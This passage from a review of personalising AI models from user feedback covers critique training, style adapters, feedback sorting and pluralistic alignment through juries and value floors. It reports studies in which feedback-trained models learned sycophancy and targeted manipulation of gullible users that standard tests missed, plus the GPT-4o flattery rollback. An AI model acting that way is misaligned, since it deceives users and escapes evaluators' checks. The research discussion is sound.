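4. The improved feedback model writes a single critique of each answer. The answering model revises accordingly, then trains to produce the revision from the question and earlier posts alone.

After training, the answering model works without critiques or narratives and has to use a person's earlier posts to predict what they would have wanted. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

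| What the model uses | Score |
|---|---|
| The question only | 0.416 |
| Posts by random other people | 0.347 |
| The asker's own posts | 0.428 |
| The asker's posts, with a written plan before answering | 0.453 |
| The asker's posts, after training on the best-scoring answers | 0.442 |
| The asker's posts, after training on critiques | 0.469 |

Training on critiques beat training on scores by about 6% and beat the model without personal information by 12.8%. But the planning method and training on scores both did slightly better on arts and entertainment. Answers were worse with other people's posts than with no posts, so the model wasn't simply benefiting from extra text.

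The study used the same marking scheme to select the critiques and to measure the result, which favours the critique-trained model. Two human annotators compared 100 pairs of answers and preferred the critique-trained model in 44% of cases and the planning method in 23%. However, they also used the marking scheme, and the people who had posted the questions were not asked to judge the answers.

These critiques may also not be very personal. One person asked how to tell when turkey stock is done, and mentioned a slow simmer and the type of bone. The critique of the first answer was that it should include signs of doneness, advice on simmering and cooking times for different bones. Any careful reader of the narrative could have written that critique. The method seems to teach a model more about what the asker needs to know than about how they like to be told. Because the same weights serve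 every asker, the model learns how to use anybody's history, while the facts about a particular person stay in their posts.

### Personas and a gate

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) focus on style in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*. They read what PRISM participants wrote about their wishes and found four recurring styles: warm, impersonal, concise and thorough. For each style they trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model or remove.

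An adapter answers a request without being told its style. A critic, which is a larger language model, reads the answer along with a description of the intended style. It writes what to change and what to keep, and states whether the answer needs changing at all. If it does, the original model rereads the answer with the critique in view and acts as the teacher, as in the token-level methods described earlier. The quantity that training reduces is

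(1/N) · Σ_i g_i · Σ_t KL(teacher ‖ student)

KL measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's, and the sums run over answers i and their tokens t. The gate g_i is 1 if answer i needs changing and 0 if the critic accepts it. N is the total number of tokens, including those in accepted answers. If the critic accepts three of four 100-token answers, the fourth answer's total is divided by 400 instead of 100. Updates therefore shrink as the adapter improves, and stop once the critic accepts every answer.

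A model trained with the gate beat one trained without it in 61% of single-answer comparisons. This is probably because the teacher is always given the style description, so without a gate it keeps pushing answers that are already warm to be warmer.

After the adapters are finished, a small classifier reads each request and picks one or two of them. Another language model judges which of two systems better suits the stated preference. The table gives the full method's win rates, counting a tie as half a win.

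| Rival | Single answers | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Style description in the prompt | 61.7% | 55.3% |
| Same training without critiques | 59.6% | 56.2% |
| Copying answers that the teacher wrote after reading the critique | 54.4% | 51.8% |

The tutoring experiment used two adapters, one that explains and one that asks questions. The feedback was the student's next reply, such as a complaint about being given facts instead of a question. A language model played students who had a hidden preference for one teaching style and who became frustrated, rude, anxious or disengaged when the tutor used the other. The last result in the tutoring column is close enough to 50% to be chance.

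Three volunteers also compared the method with putting the style description in the prompt. The method won 43 comparisons and lost 31 for single answers, and won 47 and lost 35 for tutoring, with the rest tied. Either margin could easily have arisen by chance, though the method came out ahead in both, as it did in the model's verdicts.

Neither system has learned from a real individual's comments. Shen and colleagues fit four group styles and used a language model to rewrite the test requests so that they hinted at the preference. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can learn a style from critiques, but real people don't write tidy critiques, and they may want something that no group style covers.

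### What real users write back

Chatbot users often comment on answers without being asked. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) annotated 109 real conversations in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and much of it was indirect. For example, a user who writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" implies that the first plot wasn't good enough.

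The researchers collected conversations in which users made negative remarks from two datasets. LMSYS contains conversations from people comparing chatbots, and WildChat contains conversations from people using one for everyday tasks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new answer to each original request, either with or without access to the user's remark. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on sets of 20,000 of these answers. In each cell, the first number is the score after training on answers written without the remark, and the second is the score after training on answers written with it.

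| Model and source of remarks | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Vicuna 7B, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral 7B, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Mistral 7B, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the remarks helped in three cases out of four on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, but hurt every time on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests. Vicuna even scored lower there than the 26.0 it had scored before any training.

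Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows them less closely. A second result, from the LMSYS data, fits this explanation. A reward model compared answers written with and without the user's remark. It scored the answer that used the remark higher 48% of the time when it was given the remark, and 19% of the time when it was given only the original request. By this measure, using the remark didn't clearly help even for the user who made it, and the answer was usually worse for someone who asked the same question without the remark.

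Praise was rare and a poor guide. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were lower in quality than average, and many came from people who tried to get around a chatbot's safety rules and then thanked it for complying. Detecting feedback is also unreliable. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the remarks the researchers had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

### A correction for everyone, or one person's wish?

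A method that learns from a whole comment at once applies every remark in it to the same users, which is a problem for comments like Dan's on the bridge summary. "The vote was in March" is true whoever is reading, so every user benefits if the model learns to check dates. But "One sentence is enough" should affect only the summaries Dan gets.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate them. Their system, SLIFT, has a language model split each message into single points and compare each point with the original task. Let V be the set of all answers that fully satisfy the task. A point is then one of three things:

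- a fix, if every answer in V has the property it asks for
- a refinement, if some answers in V have the property and others don't
- nothing to learn from, if it is vague, conflicts with the task or makes a new request

Correcting the date is a fix, because no correct summary puts the vote in May. Limiting the summary to one sentence is a refinement, unless the task had already set that limit. "Sharpen it up!" is probably too vague to teach the model anything, which would be the right result because Dan says it out of habit.

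Fixes train one adapter, the generalist, and change the model's default behaviour. Refinements train a second adapter, the specialist. It takes the task and the generalist's answer as input, and either leaves the answer alone or writes an instruction for improving it. If the task is to explain a technical idea, for example, the instruction might be to add an everyday analogy.

In WildFB, a set of remarks from real users, the Qwen3-8B model that became one version of the system labelled 19.4% of the points as fixes, 42.9% as refinements and 37.7% as nothing to learn from. By these labels, a developer who treated every point as a correction for everyone would be wrong about four times in five.

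Keeping fixes and refinements separate helped moderately. On a benchmark of learning from simulated feedback, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 49.8 before training and 53.2 after it, compared with 51.1 when both went through the same adapter. The specialist also has to learn when to leave an answer alone. Without examples of such answers, accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 69.7% to 57.6%, apparently because the specialist kept revising answers that already met the instructions.

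The models learned less from real feedback than from simulated feedback. An AI annotator judged the feedback relevant, specific and usable in 97% of the simulated tasks and 50% of the real ones. After training on real feedback, the larger model's win rate against the original answers rose by only about one percentage point.

SLIFT distinguishes what a task requires from what it merely allows, which is close to but not the same as distinguishing what everyone wants from what one person wants. The specialist never learns who is asking, and one message isn't enough to tell a personal preference from a convention. It may therefore mistake Dan's wish for a single sentence for a convention of council stories, and give Anna a single sentence too.

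*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studies the earlier decision of whether a reaction contains a verdict at all. A small model shopped in a simulated online store and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have succeeded. When it learned from true outcomes, its score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

When it judged its own attempts instead, it improved almost as fast but lost most of the gain within two weeks. Kongsilp also tried having a separate model read the reactions of simulated users. One version of this reader mistook politeness, an idiosyncrasy of phrasing, for a judgement of quality. When the model bought nothing for one shopper, the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the reader gave this reaction the top score. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night, and each had learned from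 one to three polite messages like this.

An improved reader first checks whether the user gave a clear verdict on the result, then whether that verdict was good. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs then did nearly as well as with the true outcome for two weeks, but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Their lessons were still accurate but few.

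Clear verdicts don't help if users can't see what happened. In a customer-service simulation, 80% of the lessons were failures that customers had thanked the model for, because the customers couldn't check whether it had changed their booking. Kongsilp's reader doesn't try to separate general corrections from personal wishes, so a full system would also need something like SLIFT.

| System | How it limits what a remark can change |
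|---|---|
| Salemi and Zamani | Shared weights learn to use personal history, which stays in the prompt |
| Shen and colleagues | Only a few named styles can be learned, each in its own adapter |
| Li, Pan and colleagues | Requirements of the task change the default; optional refinements are applied case by case |
| Kongsilp | Only clear verdicts count |

### A written note or a change of weights

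A developer who has identified Ben's wish still has to store it somewhere. The simplest option is a note, such as "Ben wants one-sentence summaries", which the system adds to the prompt whenever Ben asks for something. The alternative is to store the wish in the model's weights through training.

Notes are much easier to inspect and undo than changes to the weights. Ben can read the note, correct it to "one sentence for news, more for budgets", or delete it. Nobody can read a preference directly off the weights, and if the same weights were trained on many people's comments, a developer can't remove the effect of Ben's without retraining or going back to an older version. Adapters fall in between, because a developer can detach one completely but can't easily delete a single habit from it.

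Switching adapters can also be quick. In a test by Shen and colleagues, simulated students changed their preferred teaching style partway through a lesson without announcing it. The classifier could choose the other adapter as soon as a student's reply showed the change. Over the whole lesson, 76.7% of the students' replies contained no objection, compared with 79.2% for a version given information about the change in advance.

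Whether notes or weights generalise better is less clear. Li, Pan and colleagues compared several ways of learning from the same conversations and tested them on new tasks. These are the average scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No learning | 49.2 |
| Looking up relevant old conversations | 48.8 to 49.0 |
| Four systems that keep organised notes | 43.0 to 47.5 |
| Three standard ways of training the weights | 47.8 to 49.6 |
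| SLIFT | 55.9 |

Giving the model notes made it slightly worse on new tasks, perhaps because it received notes that didn't apply. But standard training barely helped either. The gain came from sorting the remarks before training on them, and a memory system could sort remarks too. The tasks also tested general skill, and a note about Ben's taste might work much better when the task is to write for Ben.

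The evidence slightly favours teaching manner through the weights rather than through a prompt. The adapters beat prompts containing the same style descriptions, though the margin was clear only to the model judge and doubtful according to the volunteers. A description like "warm and relaxed" can be read in many ways, and critiques of actual answers can rule out some of them.

The first system in this section keeps personal details in text that the person can delete, and trains the shared weights to use such details. The results suggest that this is a sensible split. Adding the asker's posts to the prompt raised the score by only 0.012, and training the model to use them raised it by a further 0.041.

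### From fitting to pleasing

The main objection to this is that a person's approval doesn't separate good taste from flattery. Suppose Ben campaigned to close the bridge. He likes summaries that are one sentence long and summaries that call the closure the right decision. Both preferences appear in his comments, so a model trained to earn his approval will learn both. Satisfying the second is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful.

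In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. A few of these users were easily influenced and approved of answers that encouraged them to act against their own interests. The model learned to recognise them from cues in what they wrote and to give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

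An example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose the susceptible 2% approve of a flattering answer 90% of the time and an honest one 40% of the time, while everyone else approves of the flattering answer 20% of the time and the honest one 80% of the time. If the model has to treat everyone alike, honesty earns 79.2% approval (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.8) and flattery earns 21.4%. If it can tell the groups apart, it does best by flattering the 2% and being honest with the rest, which earns 80.2% (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8). The group's size affects how much the model gains and how many examples it has to learn from, but not which treatment of that group earns the most approval.

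Pooling feedback from anonymous annotators offers some protection, because a model trained on it can exploit only the weaknesses that many of them share. Personalisation removes this protection, since a model that can learn that Ben likes short answers can also learn who rewards flattery.

The behaviour was hard to detect and remove. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard sycophancy tests, because those tests didn't contain the cues. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training data and using another model to filter out harmful conversations. Both helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. The users were simulated and their descriptions specified that they were gullible, so the experiments show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does in practice.

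OpenAI had a milder problem with real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering and agreeable. The company withdrew the update within days. In its post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In a follow-up, it said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Because this feedback was pooled across users, the flattery reached everyone.

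Paid annotators may favor agreement less than users do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) checked whether people prefer the more agreeable of two answers. In the crowdworker dataset HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, the five-country dataset, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreement also came from cases where the user was right. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions. When users there made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, they favored the more agreeable answer by 23 points, whereas annotators in Community Alignment slightly favored the less agreeable one.

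### Does personalisation raise sycophancy?

Recent measurements suggest that giving a model a profile of its user usually makes it more agreeable, though the effect varies greatly between models. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without a profile based on each student's conversations, and checked how often the models found no fault with the person asking. The profiles raised this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. They made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

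Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after a long synthetic conversation that didn't involve any of the students.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a stricter measure, counting agreement only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. All 14 models became more sycophantic, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

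Neither study changed the models' weights, so keeping preferences in readable notes doesn't prevent the problem. Notes may make it worse. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that simply reread the old conversations, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts memories. A note such as "Ben supports closing the bridge" may leave out the doubts he expressed at the time.

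### Taste in form, facts held fixed

Defenders of personalisation can reply that one of Ben's two wishes concerns the form of the summary and the other concerns its claims. A system could learn the first without the second, for example by rewarding answers that match Ben's taste only if they pass an accuracy check.

Some evidence supports this. Shen and colleagues told the critic they used for single answers not to comment on facts, and the style adapters for those answers did about as well as the original model on mathematics and general knowledge. The tutoring adapters' factual error rate was one percentage point lower than when the same styles were put in a prompt. SLIFT also left general knowledge unchanged. But no user is hoping for a particular answer in a mathematics test, so it can't show whether a warm model has become less likely to contradict people. The models whose answers barely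 changed in response to profiles, such as Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.1, are better evidence that a model can have information about a person without giving in to them.

Other results suggest that form and content are hard to train separately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. In their own experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write marking schemes for pleasant qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the scheme for "social harmony", judges were supposed to reward answers that avoid correcting a user who is factually wrong. Across 20 such qualities, chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble, models trained to show the quality agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with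 36.9% for models trained towards the opposite quality.

Luo and colleagues' experiment on superfluous code suggests the same thing, since their model seems to have confused a disliked style with mistakes. If the warm answers in someone's feedback are also the ones that agreed with them, a model may learn that warmth means agreement.

A model can also please someone without stating anything false. A one-sentence summary has room for the March vote and perhaps one more fact. For Ben, a model might add that the bridge needed repairs, and for an opponent of the closure, that four councillors voted against it. In a similar case, Jain and colleagues found that when a model had correctly inferred students' political views, the students rated its political explanations as closer to those views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A check for false claims wouldn't catch this, so *OP-Bench*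 (2026), a test of excessive personalisation, treats sycophancy about values separately from sycophancy about facts.

A stricter arrangement would have the model choose the content before it gets any information about the user. It would list the facts in order of importance, and a second step would fit as many as possible into Ben's preferred form, starting from the top. SLIFT's specialist already works somewhat like this, since it revises an answer that another adapter has finished. Ben would still get his single sentence, but his views on the bridge couldn't influence which facts went into it. However, this would also prevent the model from choosing different facts when there is a good reason to. A resident who drives over the bridge every day needs the reopening date more than the vote count, and the model can't account for that without information about who is asking.

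## What should a system that serves many people learn from each of them?

A chatbot can't turn every feedback giver's preference into a rule for everyone, but it will serve many people badly if it ignores how they differ. Researchers call the design of AI systems for people with different values and preferences "pluralistic alignment."

Take a man who asks, "My mother can't live alone any more. Should she move in with me, move in with my sister or go into a care home?" Three critics comment on a draft answer that recommends the care home:

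- Ben: "One sentence would be plenty."
- Grace: "Families should look after their own."
- Frank: "The sister should take her. Caring isn't a man's job."

Ben's remark reflects a harmless quirk of style, Grace appeals to a value that many people hold and many others don't, and Frank's remark reflects a prejudice.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways in which a model can serve people who disagree.

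An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political term for the ideas the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The man would read the case for living with family, for care homes and perhaps for paid help at home. To find the range, a developer could survey people, group similar answers and drop those with too little support.

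For this purpose, the developer needs Grace's position and her reasons. Once her answer has enough support to be included, it doesn't matter how many others gave it, and the developer can ignore any wish she has to see only her own view. The danger is false balance, where a weak position is presented as equal to strong ones. Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable, since in some places enough people share Frank's view for it to qualify on numbers alone. Earlier systems produced answers that cover several views by combining several models, each trained for one community, with another that summarised their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to produce these answers directly.

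A steerable model adopts a perspective that someone chooses. If the man mentions that family duty matters most to him, the model gives him advice from that standpoint. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes personal reward models among the methods for this, where the perspective is a single person's tastes. The developer has to keep track of which perspective each remark reflects, because Grace's comment is evidence of what people who value family duty would advise. The developer can discard her other habits, unless the model is meant to imitate Grace herself. If she also dislikes bullet points, a model that learned this as part of "family duty" would be stereotyping. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined perspectives erase differences among the people they are supposed to represent.

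A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population does. If half the population would choose family care, 30% a care home and 20% paid help, the model recommends them with those probabilities. It needs only each critic's answer and enough background information to match the sample to the population, not the critic's reasons, phrasing or strength of feeling. This is useful for simulating a survey but not for advising a family, whose recommendation would be chosen at random. The model also reproduces prejudices as often as they occur in the population.

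Ordinary training seems to work against this third form. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with those of real populations, before and after the models were trained to be assistants. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 means a perfect match. The distance grew for nearly all the models they tested. Those models are old, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues found in 2025 that 21 newer ones still varied less in their preferences than people in five countries did.

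### Choosing a jury

A classifier trained on majority labels reproduces the views of the largest group of annotators, usually without anyone having decided that it should. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) wanted developers to choose openly whose views a classifier follows. They used 107,620 social media comments from a dataset in which 17,280 annotators had rated toxicity from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. Their network learned to predict how each annotator would rate any comment. A developer then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median of those averages.

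Suppose a comment insults a group that makes up 5% of the annotators. Members of the group would rate its toxicity 3, and everyone else would rate it 0.6. The average over all annotators is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.72, which is below the researchers' toxicity threshold of 1. If the developer gives the group four of twelve seats, the same ratings average 1.4, and the comment counts as toxic.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. These juries contained 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset's implicit juries, and they changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The choice of jury therefore matters, but this result doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. That depends on who should decide what a community tolerates, which the moderators were deciding when they assigned the seats.

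The developer also has to choose how to combine the jurors' judgements. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a family of formulas with an adjustable number α:

w = ((1/n) · Σ_i u_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here u_i is how much juror i values an answer, and n is the number of jurors. With α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. Larger values of α favour the least satisfied juror, and α = 1 denotes the geometric mean. If two jurors value one answer at 9 and 1 and another at 4 and 4, the first answer has the higher average (5 to 4), but the second has the higher geometric mean (4 to 3).

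### Juries that change over time

Gordon and colleagues tested their juries on classifying comments. Freedman applies the idea to choosing what a language model will answer, and adds a way to keep up as values change. An AI system built in 1956 and never updated, she argues, would still be promoting values that now seem repressive. Her adaptive pluralistic alignment has three stages:

1. The developer fits a personal reward model to each person, in the form of weights on shared features.
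2. For each request, the language model drafts several different answers. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. From time to time, new people judge a small selection of the original comparisons. The developer fits only their weights and adds them to the pool of jurors.

The jurors submit rankings, so doubling all of Grace's weights would not change her vote. The system therefore keeps the direction of her preferences but discards their strength.

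Freedman simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by giving them different weights on six moral concerns, including care, equality and authority. Juries of 30 then chose among answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the winner in seven of nine cases. When jurors came from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of three questions.

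On gender equality, the mixed jury most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite answer under two of the rules, one that counts only first choices and one that eliminates the weakest answers in turn. Under the other two, Borda and Copeland, it most often chose the 20th-century favourite. The 21st-century favourite wasn't the most frequent choice under any rule. The 16th-century jurors agreed with each other much more than the other jurors did, which probably concentrated their first-choice votes on one answer. Since Freedman set the weights by hand, the experiment shows how the method works but not what real juries would choose.

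She also calculated the cost of keeping old jurors. If the pool contains people from the last k rounds of recruitment, and the population's values shift by at most δ per round, outdated jurors add at most

(k − 1)δ / 2

to the distance between the jury's values and the public's. With eleven rounds and a shift of 0.02 per round, this is 0.1. Keeping fewer rounds reduces the figure but leaves a smaller jury, which is more likely to be unrepresentative by chance.

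### Learning from an anonymous crowd

Juries of this kind require a record of who gave which judgement. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no such record. It represents the difference between the chosen and rejected options in each comparison as a list of numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, then finds the few directions in which these differences vary most. The method keeps each direction and its opposite, because some people want more of a quality that others want less of.

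A new user makes a few comparisons, and each direction w_i receives a weight proportional to

exp(average of log sigmoid(w_i · (chosen − rejected)))

Suppose one direction stands for speed, and each of a new user's choices scores 2 along it. The weight is then sigmoid(2) ≈ 0.88 for driving faster and sigmoid(−2) ≈ 0.12 for driving slower, so the system learns that this user likes speed.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated control tasks, including motorway driving, where users could care about speed, keeping to the right-hand lane or avoiding collisions. It predicted new users' choices better than Poddar and colleagues' method. The idea of treating preferences as directions came from a 2025 method for language models. According to Kalra and colleagues, that method was tested mainly on how well it predicted people's choices, not on whether a model trained on those predictions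 then behaved as people wanted. With text, the largest differences between answers may have little to do with what divides people. Pairs of answers about care homes might differ mostly in length, for example, in which case the method would be better at finding Ben's taste than Grace's values. The crowd can stay anonymous, but the system has to know which answers came from the new user.

### How much the feedback givers matter

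Who supplies the feedback, and in what form, can change the resulting model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then trained seven small and medium-sized models on different subsets of the ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

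Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

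In each case, the group that had judged the original answers more harshly produced the model with the better score. This might be because models learn more from harsher ratings, or because GPT-4o-mini's scoring is closer to those groups' judgments. Raters within each group also disagreed a lot (Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44), so "what women think" is an average of differing views.

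The form of the ratings had larger effects. The table shows how far training reduced toxicity:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| Every rating, two-point scale | 0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

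Ali and colleagues conclude that developers should preserve disagreement, because keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority voting. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well, even though it removes the disagreement about each answer. The gain over majority voting may come from keeping some information about how strongly people felt. Keeping only unanimous ratings did poorly, which is unsurprising because it discards the 85% of answers on which people disagreed.

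The study also assumes that less toxicity is better. Its results can show developers which ratings help reduce toxicity, but not whether people with unusual values were better served.

### Which preferences should the system serve?

All the main positions in this debate are compatible with giving Ben his single sentence, as long as only Ben gets it, but they differ over Frank.

One position is that a system should preserve individual differences, because averaging imposes the majority's taste on everyone else. Sorensen and colleagues add that people deliberate better when they meet a variety of ideas, and that many societies value pluralism for its own sake. But a system that preserved every difference would have to serve Frank too, since his preference is as sincere as Grace's. Few pluralists want that. Sorensen and colleagues would allow developers to rule out some perspectives, such as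 hate speech. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026), which uses social theory to argue for pluralism, also accepts that a system shouldn't act on every preference.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that these limits should come first. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, a belief that a system faithfully representing everyone would have to include. They write that representing every group's view of gender roles offers a choice of biases without removing bias. They also argue that people often reward answers they wouldn't endorse on reflection, such as flattery when they say they want accuracy.

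Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed minimum standard. A model should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, and must be accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that, it can adapt its style to the user, and it can adapt its advice where no external benchmark shows one side to be right. For example, they say good advice should take account of a culture's reliance on family in old age, so their proposal would allow for Grace's view.

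It is less clear that the floor excludes Frank. If he claims that men can't learn to look after people, he fails the accuracy requirement. If he claims only that daughters *ought* to do it, he has stated no fact for a benchmark to refute, and the advice is lawful. The competence requirement would rule it out in some families, for instance if the daughter lives abroad and the son lives next door, but not in all. Kazeev and Phan plainly want to exclude misogyny, so they seem to need a further commitment to equal treatment, which would be harder to defend in their terms. They respond to the objection that the floor is a product of Western culture by arguing that each part of it can be checked against something other than opinion, such as reality or outcomes, and this isn't obviously true of equal treatment.

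A third proposal is to personalise within limits that people set collectively. In a 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues propose that national or international rules come first, then the model provider's rules, and that users tailor the model's behaviour within both. The argument for this is that limits on everyone's assistant are a public matter, which no single user or company should settle alone. But Kazeev and Phan point out that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, so collective limits may not stop Frank where most people agree with him.

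The last position, which Kazeev and Phan attribute to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), is that AI systems should follow standards negotiated among everyone with a stake in them instead of matching preferences. The man's question shows why this might be better. His sister is neither the user nor a critic, yet she may end up doing the caring, and she would be unlikely to accept a standard that gave her the job because she is a woman. Kazeev and Phan object that people bring their prejudices to the negotiation, so the outcome may endorse them. This would be a particular risk if women had little power in the negotiation. Negotiation is also too slow for matters like the length of an answer, which a sensible standard would leave to users.

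### A few critics aren't the public

These arguments are about respecting the people an AI system serves, but the people who supply the feedback are usually a small and unusual sample of them. In Ali and colleagues' study, 44% of the participants were between 18 and 30 and only 4% were over 60, so a model trained on their views of care homes would learn very little from people likely to need one soon. In their 2023 review, Kirk and colleagues found at least 13 articles in which the researchers themselves did tasks such as writing prompts, setting principles or evaluating results. Researchers also influence the feedback when they write the annotators' instructions.

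Even a random sample can miss minority views if it is small. Of every 100 randomly chosen groups of 31 critics, about 20 would contain nobody with a view that 5% of the public holds (0.95³¹ ≈ 0.20). With groups of three, about 86 would. Hired critics also aren't a random sample, because they all wanted the job.

Giving more weight to underrepresented critics only partly solves this. If one of the 31 is over 70, a developer might count her feedback as a fifth of the total to reflect the number of older users. Her experience of care homes would then count for more, but so would her dislike of bullet points, and the model might learn both as the views of older people. Gordon and colleagues' system guards against this by not letting developers fill seats from groups with too few annotators and directing them to collect more data instead.

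Preserving all 31 critics' quirks would therefore represent those 31 people accurately, but not the public. Halpern and colleagues call this a generalisation problem, because a reward model has to apply what it learned from the sampled annotators to a much larger population of users. Many other people probably share an opinion like Grace's, but the developer has no reason to think that many share Ben's taste until users with the same taste turn up.

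### What OpenAI fixes and what users may shape

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, combines fixed limits with personal choice. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets limits and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

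Users are clearly allowed to shape the length of an answer. A new part of the Spec explains how a model should use conversations and memories to work out what someone wants, which would cover Ben's single sentence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the update also dropped most of the style rules. A model still needs a default style for users who haven't expressed a preference. With fewer written rules, more of that style presumably comes from training, where the habits of feedback givers can influence it.

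The values give a less clear answer about Frank. Honesty rules out false claims about what men can do. Care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected, such as the sister, but also following relevant social norms, and some communities expect daughters to look after their parents. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

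In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI wrote that it wanted AI that more people could "help shape". Under the Spec, users shape what a model does for them, but only within boundaries that OpenAI sets.
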